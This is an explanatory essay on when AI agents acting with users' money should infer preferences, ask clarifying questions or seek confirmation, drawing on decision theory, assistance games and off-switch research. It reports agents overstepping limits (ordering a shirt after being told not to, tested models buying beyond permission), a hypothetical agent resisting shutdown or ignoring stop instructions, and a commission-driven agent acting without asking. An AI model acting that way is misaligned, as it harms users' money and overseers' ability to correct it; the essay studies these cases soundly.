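# When AI agents infer what users want instead of asking, and when that is legitimate

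## Guessing, asking and permission: the basic distinctions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a joint forum of four UK regulators, describes such systems as able to assess goals, plan the steps and execute them autonomously. Many of the tasks now involve money, such as shopping, booking travel and trading shares. During a task, an agent often doesn't know something it needs to know about what the person wants. It can guess from past behaviour or ask, and either can go wrong. Over-asking means asking when the agent already had enough information and permission to act, which hands the work back to the user. Overreach means doing more without asking than the user would have allowed.

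Suppose a user has linked her current, savings and investment accounts to an agent and types, "put my spare £5,000 to work". The agent can see that the £5,000 has not moved for eight months and that she bought a share index fund twice last year, but not whether she will need the money within a year. If she won't, buying more of the same fund is a sensible reading of the request. But if the £5,000 is part of the deposit on a flat, the fund might be worth a fifth less on the day the payment is due.

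### Three gaps that look alike

To the agent, everything it lacks is a gap to fill before it can act. What it should do about each gap depends on where the answer can be found.

Some of the information the agent lacks is factual, such as the interest rate on the savings account, how many days the fund takes to return cash after a sale, and whether a £1,200 rent payment leaves the account on Friday, so that less than £5,000 is spare. The agent should look these facts up in the records it can open. If it asked the user about the fund's charges, she would only have to check the same web page the agent can read.

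No record, however, shows whether she will need the money. (A plan is not quite a preference in the everyday sense, but it is like one here because she is the only authority on it.) The agent can collect evidence, such as emails from a mortgage broker, which would make a flat purchase more likely. But she may have written to the broker in March and dropped the idea in April, or the money may be for a wedding that nobody has emailed about, or she may not have decided. More searching improves the agent's estimate, but it is still an estimate rather than her answer. The agent therefore has to choose between acting on its estimate and asking her. Which is better depends on how bad an error would be, a trade-off that decision theory can quantify.

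Even if the agent knows that the user will not need the money, is comfortable with shares and would pick the index fund herself, it may not have her permission to buy it. "Put my spare £5,000 to work" could mean "invest it" or "tell me what I should do with it", and even a perfect prediction of her choice of fund would not settle which she meant. Permission is the user's authorisation for the agent to take an action, and it exists only if she gives it, whether or not she would like the result. If the agent lacks permission, it has to get it from her or find an earlier instruction of hers that covers the purchase.

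In some shopping cases, an agent lacks only permission. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. It can order from the shop using a login token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the shop's systems have no access to the instruction not to buy.

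Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, give a less clear-cut example, in which nobody has forbidden anything. An agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and it finds a discounted wide-toe sneaker that closely matches her preferences. Whether it should buy the pair without checking also depends on factors such as whether she can return it and how the price compares with what she normally pays. They distinguish how well a product suits the user, how far the agent may go without asking, and what they call credential authority, which is the technical authorisation to transact and the only one of the three that a saved card establishes.

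### Inferring, asking and confirming

Inference means estimating what a user wants from behaviour, history or context, without asking. Elicitation means finding out by asking. For example, an agent that sees no activity in a savings account for eight months might infer that the money is available, or it might elicit the answer by asking the user, "Will you need any of this before next winter?"

An agent asks a clarifying question to learn what the user wants before it settles on an action. It asks for confirmation when it is about to take a specific action and needs the user's approval, such as "Buy £5,000 of this fund now?" Answering a clarifying question does not give that approval. For example, a user who says she will not touch the money for ten years has supplied the missing preference without telling the agent to buy anything.

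The reverse failure is easier to miss. A confirmation screen catches only the errors that the user can see on it. If she taps "yes" under a fund name and a total, she has approved the purchase, but she may not have thought about the flat, because nothing about it was on the screen. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which an order for the wrong shoe size can show the right price.

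Users can also give permission in advance through a standing instruction, which is a general instruction that covers many later actions. Two that Shimizu and colleagues use are "keep me stocked" and "replace these when they wear out". The user has not seen the later actions when she gives the instruction, so the agent has to work out which ones it covers. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, describe a buyer who tells an agent to buy the latest book on some topic when it becomes available on any platform, at the best price. If the best price anywhere is £90 for an academic hardback, the agent has to infer whether the buyer's permission extends to that purchase. In their example, the agent compares merchants and suggests the best options, and they add that a human typically still reviews and finalises the purchase.

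### Toothpaste and shares

How much this matters depends on the action. Suppose the same user has told the agent to keep the bathroom stocked. She buys a tube of toothpaste about every six weeks, and her last order was seven weeks ago. The agent does not know whether she still wants the same brand. If it guesses wrong, she has spent £3 on the wrong toothpaste, but she will probably use it anyway and can correct the next order in a few words. Interrupting her at work to ask may well bother her more than the mistake would.

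An action is reversible in practice only if the user can undo its effects and notices the mistake in time to do so. If the agent puts the £5,000 into shares on an equally good guess, the calculation changes and a mistake is harder to undo. She can sell the shares the next morning, but only at that day's price, so after a fall of a fifth she would get back £4,000. She would also discover the mistake late. She would notice the wrong toothpaste when the parcel arrived, but the wrong investment may look fine until the week she needs the cash.

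A consequential action is one that is costly or hard to undo if it is wrong, such as a payment, a trade or a contract. Cost and reversibility don't always go together, since a £40 train ticket may be non-refundable and a £900 sofa may come with free returns. Shimizu and colleagues therefore vary the two separately when they test shopping agents. They measure price against the user's own ceiling for that kind of product, because the same sum can be trivial to one person and serious to another. They add two factors: whether the product information answers the concern the user has raised, and whether there is real time pressure.

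Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent should go ahead. An agent that guesses right nine times in ten is good enough to buy toothpaste, but if it managed savings with the same accuracy, it would put one user in ten into shares with money she was about to need. Davidovic and Tourpe likewise see the main danger of agent payments as an adaptive system that can make irreversible payments without proper controls. They do not object to probabilistic reasoning itself, which payment systems have used for decades, for example in fraud scoring.

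### What agents can do with money in late 2026

Davidovic and Tourpe describe a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". In April 2026 they said adoption was still early and limited, with most products helping people find and compare goods. By November, two of the largest consumer technology companies and a large American broker had released agents that can complete a transaction.

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that works through its own app or WhatsApp, in the United States in September. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, reported more than 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, and Muse reached the UK later that month. Muse infers a good deal. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it remembers details that a person mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted, but it checks with the person before making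 a purchase or sending an email. It can then pay with a one-time-use card that hides the real card details. GeekRadar reports that connecting a retailer, letting the agent read an inbox and authorising a purchase are three different permissions, and that each purchase needs its own approval even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. The shopper still decides whether to buy, even when a request to look for a gift stays open for days.

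OpenAI followed on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay without access to the user's actual card details. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase and limits the first release to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, who use it through personal agents called dots. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects the card and approves the purchase, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele adds that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control eventually.

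The broker Robinhood already allows more. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that all of its roughly 29 million customers gained access to trading agents at the end of September. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a "Loop", a standing instruction such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. The agent works from a dedicated account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time. The reports differ slightly on confirmation. Roberts says users can opt for it, while PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) says customers approve each order by default but can turn approvals off. In both accounts an agent can trade without the customer's approval, and PYMNTS notes that the customer bears the loss from a bad trade. Robinhood (2026) also offered opt-in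 approval of every purchase in an earlier service that lets agents spend on its credit card.

These designs are roughly the opposite of what the toothpaste comparison suggests. The shopping agents stop at every purchase, even toothpaste, while a customer can leave the trading agent to run by itself. The separate account and the trading caps partly address this by limiting the damage. The shopping companies' approach is close to what the public currently accepts. In a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

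### From LookOut to language-model agents

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) examines when software should act, ask or wait, using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz derived the two thresholds between these responses from the value of each outcome to the user. A needless question usually annoys less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is worse than acting immediately. The thresholds varied with circumstances, so LookOut needed a higher probability to act when the user was absorbed in other work. Horvitz also advised "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is unsure.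 If LookOut could not tell which day a message meant, it showed the likely week and left the rest to the user. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presents the paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

Horvitz's LookOut had an easier job than a modern agent. It offered one service and faced one main doubt, whether the user wanted to schedule. A wrong guess put an unwanted calendar on the screen. Even at its most confident, it left a draft appointment for the user to edit and save, so clicking "save" served as confirmation and permission hardly came up as a separate problem. A language-model agent accepts requests as loose as the one about the £5,000, chooses among many more possible actions, and can complete a purchase itself if it has a payment method. Shimizu and colleagues give their shopping agents options similar to LookOut's: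 don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. But the right option now depends on how far the user would let the agent go, whereas for Horvitz it depended on how likely the user was to want the service. The sixteen language models they tested often went further than the user would allow, and some bought even after recording in their own output that product information the user cared about was missing.

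## When a question is worth its cost

Before an agent asks the user whether she will need her £5,000, it has to judge whether her answer would be worth the interruption. Decision theory compares two plans: the agent can choose now on what it believes, or ask first and choose afterwards. The value of information is the difference between their expected results. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. For a question q, their formula amounts to this:

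VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(y) − V

V is the expected value of the best action the agent can choose now. For each possible answer y, p(y) is the probability that the user gives it, and V(y) is the expected value of the best action after she does. The expected gain from asking is the sum of p(y)V(y) over all possible answers, minus V. The agent asks only if this gain is greater than the cost of asking.

### The £5,000 in numbers

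Suppose the user is risk-neutral, meaning she values an uncertain result at its average. Shares will earn her £300 over the year if she doesn't need the money soon. If she does, she will have to sell at a bad moment and lose £1,500. A savings account pays £100 either way.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that she will need the money early. If the agent doesn't ask, savings are the better choice at £100, because shares average 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 1,500 = −£60. If it asks first, it buys shares when she won't need the money early and picks savings when she will, which averages 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100 = £260, so asking is worth £260 − £100 = £160.

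| Chance of early need | Best blind choice | Expected result, blind | Expected result, asking first | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Savings | £100 | £260 | £160 |
| 0.05 | Shares | £210 | £290 | £80 |
| 0.01 | Shares | £282 | £298 | £16 |

The value of asking peaks at about £178, when the chance that the user will need the money early is one in nine and shares and savings have the same expected payoff. If the chance is lower, the agent would buy shares without asking, so asking protects her from a forced sale that would leave her £1,600 worse off than savings. If it is higher, the agent would choose savings, and asking can only gain her the £200 she might otherwise miss. Asking is therefore worth most when the agent is already 89% sure that she can spare the money. At 50%, where the agent is most uncertain, it is worth only £100.

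An agent shouldn't ask a question every time it is unsure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares a value-of-information method with two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With one of the models tested, the uncertainty-based methods answered ambiguous factual queries about as well but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

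People also give wrong answers. The user may say that she won't need the money and then find a flat in March. If her answer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong whichever way she answers, the value of asking falls from £160 to £112. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) considers an agent that must decide whether a new statement about a user's preferences is genuine or planted by an attacker. It proves that asking beats every rule that doesn't ask if the cost of the question plus the error rate of the answers is below the error rate without asking, with cost and errors on the same scale.

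### When no answer would change the choice

If the savings account paid £320 with instant access, it would be a better choice than shares whether or not the user needed the money early. The agent would still not know her plans, but asking about them would have no value, because her answer could not improve the agent's choice.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a rule that needs no probabilities. The agent considers every complete set of preferences that fits what it knows and works out which actions would be acceptable under each. If one action is acceptable under all of them, the agent takes it. In their example, a group choosing an apartment has left one comparison between preferences unsettled, but the same apartment comes out best either way, so the agent doesn't need to ask. If every set has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable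 under all of them, the agent asks. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose loosening a limit. Li and colleagues also build a benchmark on this rule.

The rule is safe to apply when the probabilities are mostly guesswork, but a single remote possibility is enough to trigger a question. An agent following it would ask about the £5,000 whether the chance of the user needing the money early was 1% or 20%. The agent needs some idea of the probabilities to tell those cases apart.

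An answer can be valuable even if it teaches the agent nothing about the user's tastes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no positive information value if the answer does not change the agent's belief, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. An agent may be sure that a user would like a fund, for example, but "Shall I buy it?" may still be worth asking because a yes authorises the purchase.

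Asking is worth less when a purchase is cheap and the user can return it. An agent is about to order trainers, and there is again a one-in-five chance that it has misread her. The right pair is worth £20 more to her than it costs, and the wrong pair costs her £4 in trouble to send back. Ordering without asking gains her £15.20 on average, and asking first gains her £16. The agent is just as unsure as it was about the £5,000, but the question is worth 80p instead of £160. If she has already allowed purchases like this one, she would probably prefer the agent to order without asking.

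A return is a correction after the fact, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build such corrections into their method. Their agent estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, and the second includes what it would learn if the user objected to the result. They tested it on ambiguous queries in two versions, one where the first answer was final and one where a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, their agent asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested. Relying on corrections suits a draft or a returnable pair of shoes, but not a share purchase, because the price can move before the user corrects the mistake.

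### The price of false confidence

All these sums use the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.01 chance that the user will need the money early, when the true chance is 0.2, and that a question costs the user £20 in time and annoyance. The agent calculates that the question is worth only £16, so it buys shares without asking and expects a gain of £282. The true expected result is a loss of £60. If it had asked, the user would have come out £240 ahead on average, after subtracting the £20 cost of the question.

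The opposite mistake is much cheaper. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.2 when it is really 0.01 asks a question it could have skipped, and the user ends up with £278 on average instead of £282. In this example, overconfidence costs her £300 and underconfidence costs her £4. The gap would narrow if the agent asked her about everything it did, because each needless question costs her something.

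Language models estimate these probabilities better in some domains than in others. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, simulates the user's possible answers to each question, and asks only if the best question's expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking it. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. But the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals, even though a correct diagnosis carried ten times the reward. And when the researchers raised the penalty to its highest level in one set of tests, the agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. The first agent could also have chosen not to ask, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would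 help.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. The models seemed to use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the request. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the explicit calculation satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and used about five times as many questions. A language model played the user in these tests, so it is still unknown how real users would react to the questions.

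### Thresholds for acting, asking and waiting

Horvitz used the same arithmetic in LookOut, the email assistant, but arranged it so that the program didn't have to redo the calculation for every message. The expected value of each response is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The line runs from the response's value if she doesn't want the service to its value if she does. At any probability the program should choose the response whose line is highest, so the best response changes only at thresholds where two lines cross.

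The £5,000 example has three such lines, plotted against the chance that the user can spare the money. As that chance goes from 0 to 100%, the line for buying shares rises from −£1,500 to £300, the line for savings stays at £100, and the line for asking, which costs £20, rises from £80 to £280. If the agent could not ask, it should buy shares once it was 89% sure that the user could spare the money. Being able to ask raises that threshold to 98.75%. The agent should ask between 10% and 98.75%, and leave the money in savings below 10%.

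The band for asking narrows as questions become more expensive. If an interruption costs £100, for example because the user is taking an exam, the agent should ask only between 50% and about 94%. The band disappears above roughly £178, because no answer could be worth that much.

Horvitz let users set these numbers themselves, either by entering a value for each outcome or by choosing the two thresholds directly. He pointed out that a chosen threshold still implies a set of values. For example, a user who tells the agent to buy shares without asking whenever it is 95% sure is behaving as if one question cost her £80. She may not have meant that, so an agent could usefully show her the figure.

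### Questions that pay only together

So far the agent has considered one question at a time. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows how this can lead it to ask nothing when it should ask several. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a series of decisions by an agent that cannot see everything relevant. Here, the agent cannot see how much the user values each outcome. At every step it either asks a question, which has a cost, and updates its beliefs, or makes the final decision. The value of a question therefore includes the value of any further questions that its answer makes worthwhile.

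In an example from Boutilier, an agent that values questions one at a time asks nothing, although a few questions together would lead to a better choice. There are seven possible outcomes, valued from 0 to 1. The user values two neighbouring outcomes among the first six at about 0.95 each, and the other four at about 0.05. The seventh is a safe option worth about 0.75. The agent can choose the safe option or one of six gambles, each with an equal chance of leading to either of two neighbouring outcomes. If it doesn't know which pair she prefers, it expects only 0.35 from any gamble, so it chooses the safe option. If it asks whether she likes one particular outcome and she says yes, two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble averages 0.725, which is still below 0.75. No single answer changes the decision, but at most three questions would identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95,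 minus only 0.02 per question, ignoring a small chance of wrong answers.

The same thing can happen with the £5,000. Learning both that the user has no plans to buy a flat and that she has an emergency fund might justify shares, even if neither answer would alone. With only one answer, the agent might still have to allow for her needing the money to buy a flat or to live on if she lost her job.

Looking more than one question ahead takes much more computing. Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of preparation for a problem with four outcomes, although it could then choose each step in hundredths of a second. It also sometimes got into loops or asked nonsensical questions because its estimates of long-run value were rough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues still look only one question ahead and list this as a limitation. Choosing which question to ask is a separate problem with its own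 methods.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second player, whereas Boutilier treats her as a source of answers. In the paper's model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows what she wants, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over the possibilities. Both gain when the robot understands her better, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, and neither behavior has to be programmed in.

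They illustrate the human's side with an example about office supplies. The human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she works as though she were alone, she makes two staples, and the robot learns only that she prefers staples by some unknown margin. If it initially considered every margin equally likely, it will make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better by making one of each. Her own two items are then worth 0.02 less, but they show the robot that she values the two kinds almost equally. The index funds that a user bought last year are like the two staples, because she bought them for herself and not to instruct a future agent.

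*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to the worry that a machine might stop people from switching it off because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes waiting as letting the human decide. For a shopping or investment agent, waiting means asking the user for confirmation.

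If the human is rational and allows the action only when it is good for her, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the average benefit when the action is good and the average harm when it is bad, each weighted by the probability of that case. In the £5,000 example, savings are the "off" position, and shares are £200 better if the user can spare the money and £1,600 worse if she can't. If there is a 0.2 chance that she needs the money early, the two amounts are £160 and £320, so waiting is worth £160, the same as the value of the question in the table. At 0.05 and 0.01, waiting is worth £80 and £16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result is analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

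The agent's incentive to leave the off switch alone weakens if the human makes mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a large off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, an agent with no uncertainty will not leave the switch alone. Waiting for the human's response is also pointless if that response has nothing to do with her interests. A user who taps "yes" on every confirmation screen gets the same result as one whose agent never asks, but with more interruptions.

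The user may also lack information that the agent has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old code, written for 1.0, or new code, written for 2.0. Running old code scores 3 on version 1.0 and -1 on version 2.0, running new code scores -5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, and running nothing scores 0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that the decision can safely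 rest with the user if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. They also show that telling her only part of it can make deferring less attractive to the assistant, so adding more information to a confirmation screen doesn't always help.

### Objections and replies

These results depend on quantities that are hard to obtain, including how much an interruption burdens the user. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question and say that modelling mental effort accurately is an open research problem. In one of their tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on message length, with no penalty for messages under a word limit. Neither penalty depends on when the question arrives, although *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments showing that people take time to recover from badly timed interruptions. Horvitz partly addressed timing by recording how long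 people read a message before they opened their calendars, and delaying LookOut's offers to match.

For a consequential action, a rough estimate of what an interruption costs is usually good enough. If there is a 0.2 chance that the user will need the £5,000 early, the agent should ask her first, both when the interruption costs £2 and when it costs £150. The exact cost matters more for trainers and toothpaste, though a wrong decision about whether to ask loses little each time. The off-switch result assumes that the human's feedback is free, and Garber and colleagues note that it fails without that assumption. If a question costs £20, an agent that puts the chance of early need at 1% has no reason to wait for her.

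Carey (2017) objects more seriously in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent defers only about things it knows it is unsure of. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One agent in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, making it value the bad outcome at 54. That agent takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. A loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up. A stop instruction doesn't help if the agent is free to weigh it, because the agent is certain that its mistaken value is correct.

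Carey's partial remedy is a fixed rule that the agent must obey the stop instruction, which its estimates cannot override. The human can then order the safe action and stop any agent that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This works only if the agent can't avoid the situations in which the rule applies. A cap that the bank enforces meets that condition better than one written into the agent's instructions.

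A fixed rule can also be cheap. Suppose an agent must always ask before it moves £5,000 of a user's money into shares, and it estimates a 0.01 probability that she doesn't want the move. If that estimate is right, the rule costs her £4. If the true probability is 0.2, the rule saves her £300. The rule is therefore worth having if the agent underestimates the probability this much in more than about 1.3% of such cases.

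It may be hard to tell whether an agent does better than that, because large losses are rare. Near the bottom of the table, the value of a question is the chance of early need times £1,600, so an estimate of that chance that is five times too low makes the question look five times less valuable. An agent that has seen 100 similar users, none of whom needed the money early, can't confidently rule out a 3% chance, at which the question is worth £48. The loss may also be larger than it looks, since a user who misses her deposit may lose the flat. If that made a forced sale as bad for her as losing £3,000, the question would be worth £31 even at a 1% chance.

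One reply is to stop relying on a single probability. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) calculates the value of information for a set of probability distributions. If the agent can only put the chance of early need between 0.01 and 0.2, the question is worth between £16 and £178, and a cautious agent would pay £20 to ask it. But an agent with a wide enough range will ask about almost everything, so someone still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

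The last problem is whose benefit the agent is calculating, and better estimates don't solve it. In an assistance game, the agent's reward is the user's reward by definition. Boutilier noted that a system could instead maximise its own utility, such as profit, and use what it knows about the user's preferences to predict what she will buy. She might then have reason to hide them. Suppose a developer earns £15 whenever the agent buys shares and nothing when it chooses savings. If the chance of early need is 0.2, the developer always earns £15 when the agent buys without asking, and £12 on average when it asks first. But buying without asking lowers the user's expected result from £240 to −£60.

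Boutilier suggested this as a variation to study and had not observed it. A developer that loses customers' savings will also lose customers, but it earns the commission first. A rule from outside the company that requires the agent to ask would help. Letting users set the thresholds would also help, but many people never change a default, and developers may be the ones who choose it, as they did for LookOut.

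## How agents infer preferences from behaviour

An agent that doesn't ask the user must estimate the 0.2 chance that she will need her £5,000 early from the record of what she has done: her purchases, clicks and messages, and whatever the agent stored about her in earlier sessions. It picks out the parts that bear on her preferences, combines them into a user profile, and uses the profile to rank its possible actions. It can estimate other things about her in the same way, such as the largest purchase she would let it make without asking.

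About seven in ten events carried no information about preferences in the data that Hossain and colleagues used to build CAPTURE, a system that manages an agent's memory of its user. CAPTURE extracts claims from the rest and labels each with its scope (all coffee, or only coffee for the office), likely duration, confidence level and source. Some tools also weight evidence by type. A memory tool in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) gives 1 point for a pattern of behaviour, 2 for a direct statement and 3 or 4 for a complaint. It keeps only passages that score at least 5, so a pattern of behaviour isn't enough on its own, though a direct statement plus a complaint can be.

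### The noisy-choice model

How much a purchase reveals depends on how reliably people buy what they like. The standard model makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × u(c))

Here u(c) is the option's utility, or how much the person values it after taking the price into account. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that she chooses at random if β is 0 and always takes the best option as β approaches infinity. Suppose a shop sells a £3 bag of coffee and a £6 bag, and the £3 bag's utility to her is one unit higher. She buys the £3 bag 50% of the time if β is 0, 73% if β is 1, and 95% if β is 3. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by showing that it adds the fewest assumptions when the agent knows only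 that she does well enough on average.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the model to infer a person's utilities from her choices. The agent considers the utilities she might have, calculates how probable each would make the choices it observed, and shifts its belief towards those that fit best. For a series of linked decisions, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) replaces u(c) with the total reward she can expect if she takes an action and then acts optimally. The agent can then allow for someone buying cheap coffee because she is saving for a holiday.

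Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user prefers the £3 bag by one unit and that she prefers the £6 bag by one unit. Each time she buys the £3 bag, the odds that she prefers it are multiplied by exp(β). After five purchases they are 148 to 1 if β is 1, but only 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.2. If the agent assumes β is 1 when it is really 0.2, it will be over 99% sure that she prefers the £3 bag when it should be 73% sure. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* finds that overestimating β is especially harmful and that estimating it from data helps. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with how reliable each choice is likely to be, so a purchase made in a hurry could count for less.

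The model also assumes that people know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and models someone who gradually learns her own tastes. For a newcomer to coffee, the bags she bought most recently would then be better evidence of what she likes than the first ones.

### Five cheap bags of coffee

Now suppose the user has bought the cheapest coffee five times this month. She may be thrifty, or she may be short of cash and looking forward to the better coffee after payday. With β at 1 and one unit between the two bags, the explanations compare like this:

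| Explanation | Chance of buying cheap before payday | Chance of doing so five times running | Chance of buying cheap after payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | 73% | 21% | 73% |
| Short of cash | 73% | 21% | 27% |

The five purchases are equally probable under both explanations, so they don't change the agent's odds. If it started at 60 to 40 in favour of thrift, it would still be at 60 to 40 after fifty more purchases before payday. But the explanations predict opposite choices after payday, so an agent that orders the cheap bag then has a 40% chance of buying the one she likes less.

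Other data could help the agent tell thrift from a shortage of cash. A bank balance of £4,000 would be strong evidence that she wasn't short of cash. A balance of £12 would be weaker evidence that she was, since thrifty people run out of money too. One purchase after payday would multiply the odds by 2.7 in one direction or the other. The agent could also ask whether she wants the better coffee now that she has been paid. The £5,000 raises the same difficulty, because she might have made no withdrawals for eight months whether she had no plans for the money or was keeping it for a flat.

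### Why complete data would not be enough

The coffee problem arises because the agent has seen the user in only one situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even an agent that knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't work out what she wants. The paper models behaviour as the product of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (the procedure, biases included, that turns her wants into actions). The agent sees only the actions, and any reward function could have produced them, given a suitable planner.

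Suppose a user buys cheap coffee before payday and better coffee afterwards. She may want exactly that and choose well, want the reverse and make the worst possible choice every time, or want nothing in particular and buy from habit. All three explanations fit every purchase she will ever make, but a helpful agent would copy her choices under the first, reverse them under the second, and do neither under the third.

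Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough for an agent to work out what a user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the account in which the user always chooses badly is about as short as the one in which she chooses well, because reversing both her wants and the way she acts on them takes only a double negation. The account in which she acts from habit is among the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that a realistic account is longer, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

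To infer preferences from behaviour, an agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, or they could not agree as often as they do about what someone else wants. The noisy-choice model includes one when β is positive, which means that a person is more likely to choose an option the more she wants it. This rules out a user who always chooses the coffee she likes least, so the agent can begin to infer what she wants from what she chooses.

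But the model treats mistakes as random, and many are not. Suppose a user forgets to cancel a streaming subscription and it renews twelve times. If the agent treats each renewal as a noisy choice, with β at 1 and one unit at stake, it will put the odds that she wants the subscription at about 160,000 to 1. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach a goal does not show that someone wanted to fail. Asking her about the subscription would probably clear this up, though they also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

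Inference can still be useful despite these problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses how much ambiguity about preferences remains under several popular models of how people choose, and which errors in those models inference can tolerate. It concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Reordering toothpaste may be narrow enough, but managing someone's savings is not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference needs richer models of people's limited rationality.

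### Memory files, profiles and stereotypes

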